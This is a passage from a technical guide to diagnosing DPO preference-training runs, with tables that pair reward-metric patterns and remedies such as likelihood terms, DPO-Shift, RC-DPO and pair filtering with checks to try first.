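A control run can separate the two effects. It starts from the same model and trains for the same number of steps with the likelihood term alone. If the chosen reward reaches 1.2 in the control and 1.3 in the full run, the preference loss contributed little to the rise. Other remedies affect other metrics, as the table shows, but tests on the model's own responses remain informative whichever remedy is used.

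| Change | Reading it controls or distorts | Reading that stays informative |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term or DPO-Positive | Chosen reward | Margin and accuracy on held-out pairs |
| DPO-Shift | Chosen reward, and the margin if the software includes $f$ | Accuracy from the original rewards; probe responses |
| RC-DPO | Signs of the two rewards in each pair | Held-out loss; probe responses |
| Anchored or separate losses | Level of each reward | Held-out accuracy; probe responses |
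| Filtering | All four numbers on the filtered pairs | Accuracy on unfiltered held-out pairs, by kind of pair |
| Fresh pairs | Rewards after a change of reference model | Log-ratios against the original model |
| Smaller steps | Any comparison at the same step | Chosen reward at the same margin |

The likelihood term also changes the total loss at step zero. With a $\lambda$ of 0.02 and a chosen log-probability of −120, it adds 2.4 to the preference loss. Logging the two terms separately makes it possible to check that the preference loss still starts at 0.693.

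### From a pattern to a first change

The table below pairs common patterns with the cheapest useful check. It assumes that the run has passed the checks for implementation faults.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Check that tells them apart | Change to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy high, both rewards falling fast | Steps too large, or many similar pairs | Halve the learning rate and compare at equal margins | Keep the lower rate if the fall shrinks; otherwise filter |
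| Chosen reward falling, responses as good or better | Benign displacement | Samples and probe responses | None |
| Chosen reward falling, refusals falling | Pairs of two refusals, or labels that favour compliance | Count the pairs of each kind | Filter the pairs, or correct the labels |
| Both rewards rising | Likelihood term too strong, or a longer chosen gradient | Set $\lambda$ to zero for a short run | Lower $\lambda$, or try RC-DPO if there was no term |
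| Training accuracy near 100%, held-out accuracy flat | Memorization, or noisy labels | Have people relabel some held-out pairs | Stop earlier, or clean the labels |
| Held-out accuracy rising, win rate falling | Length shortcut, or over-optimization | Length-adjusted win rate at each checkpoint | Use an earlier checkpoint, then collect fresh pairs |
| Margin near zero after warm-up | Learning rate too low, or labels with no clear pattern | Train an explicit reward model on the same pairs | Raise the rate if that model does well; otherwise fix the data |

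It is best to make one change at a time, starting each run from the same model and using the same held-out prompts. If a developer filters the pairs and adds a likelihood term in the same run, either change could explain a better refusal rate, and the likelihood term will raise the chosen reward in any case.
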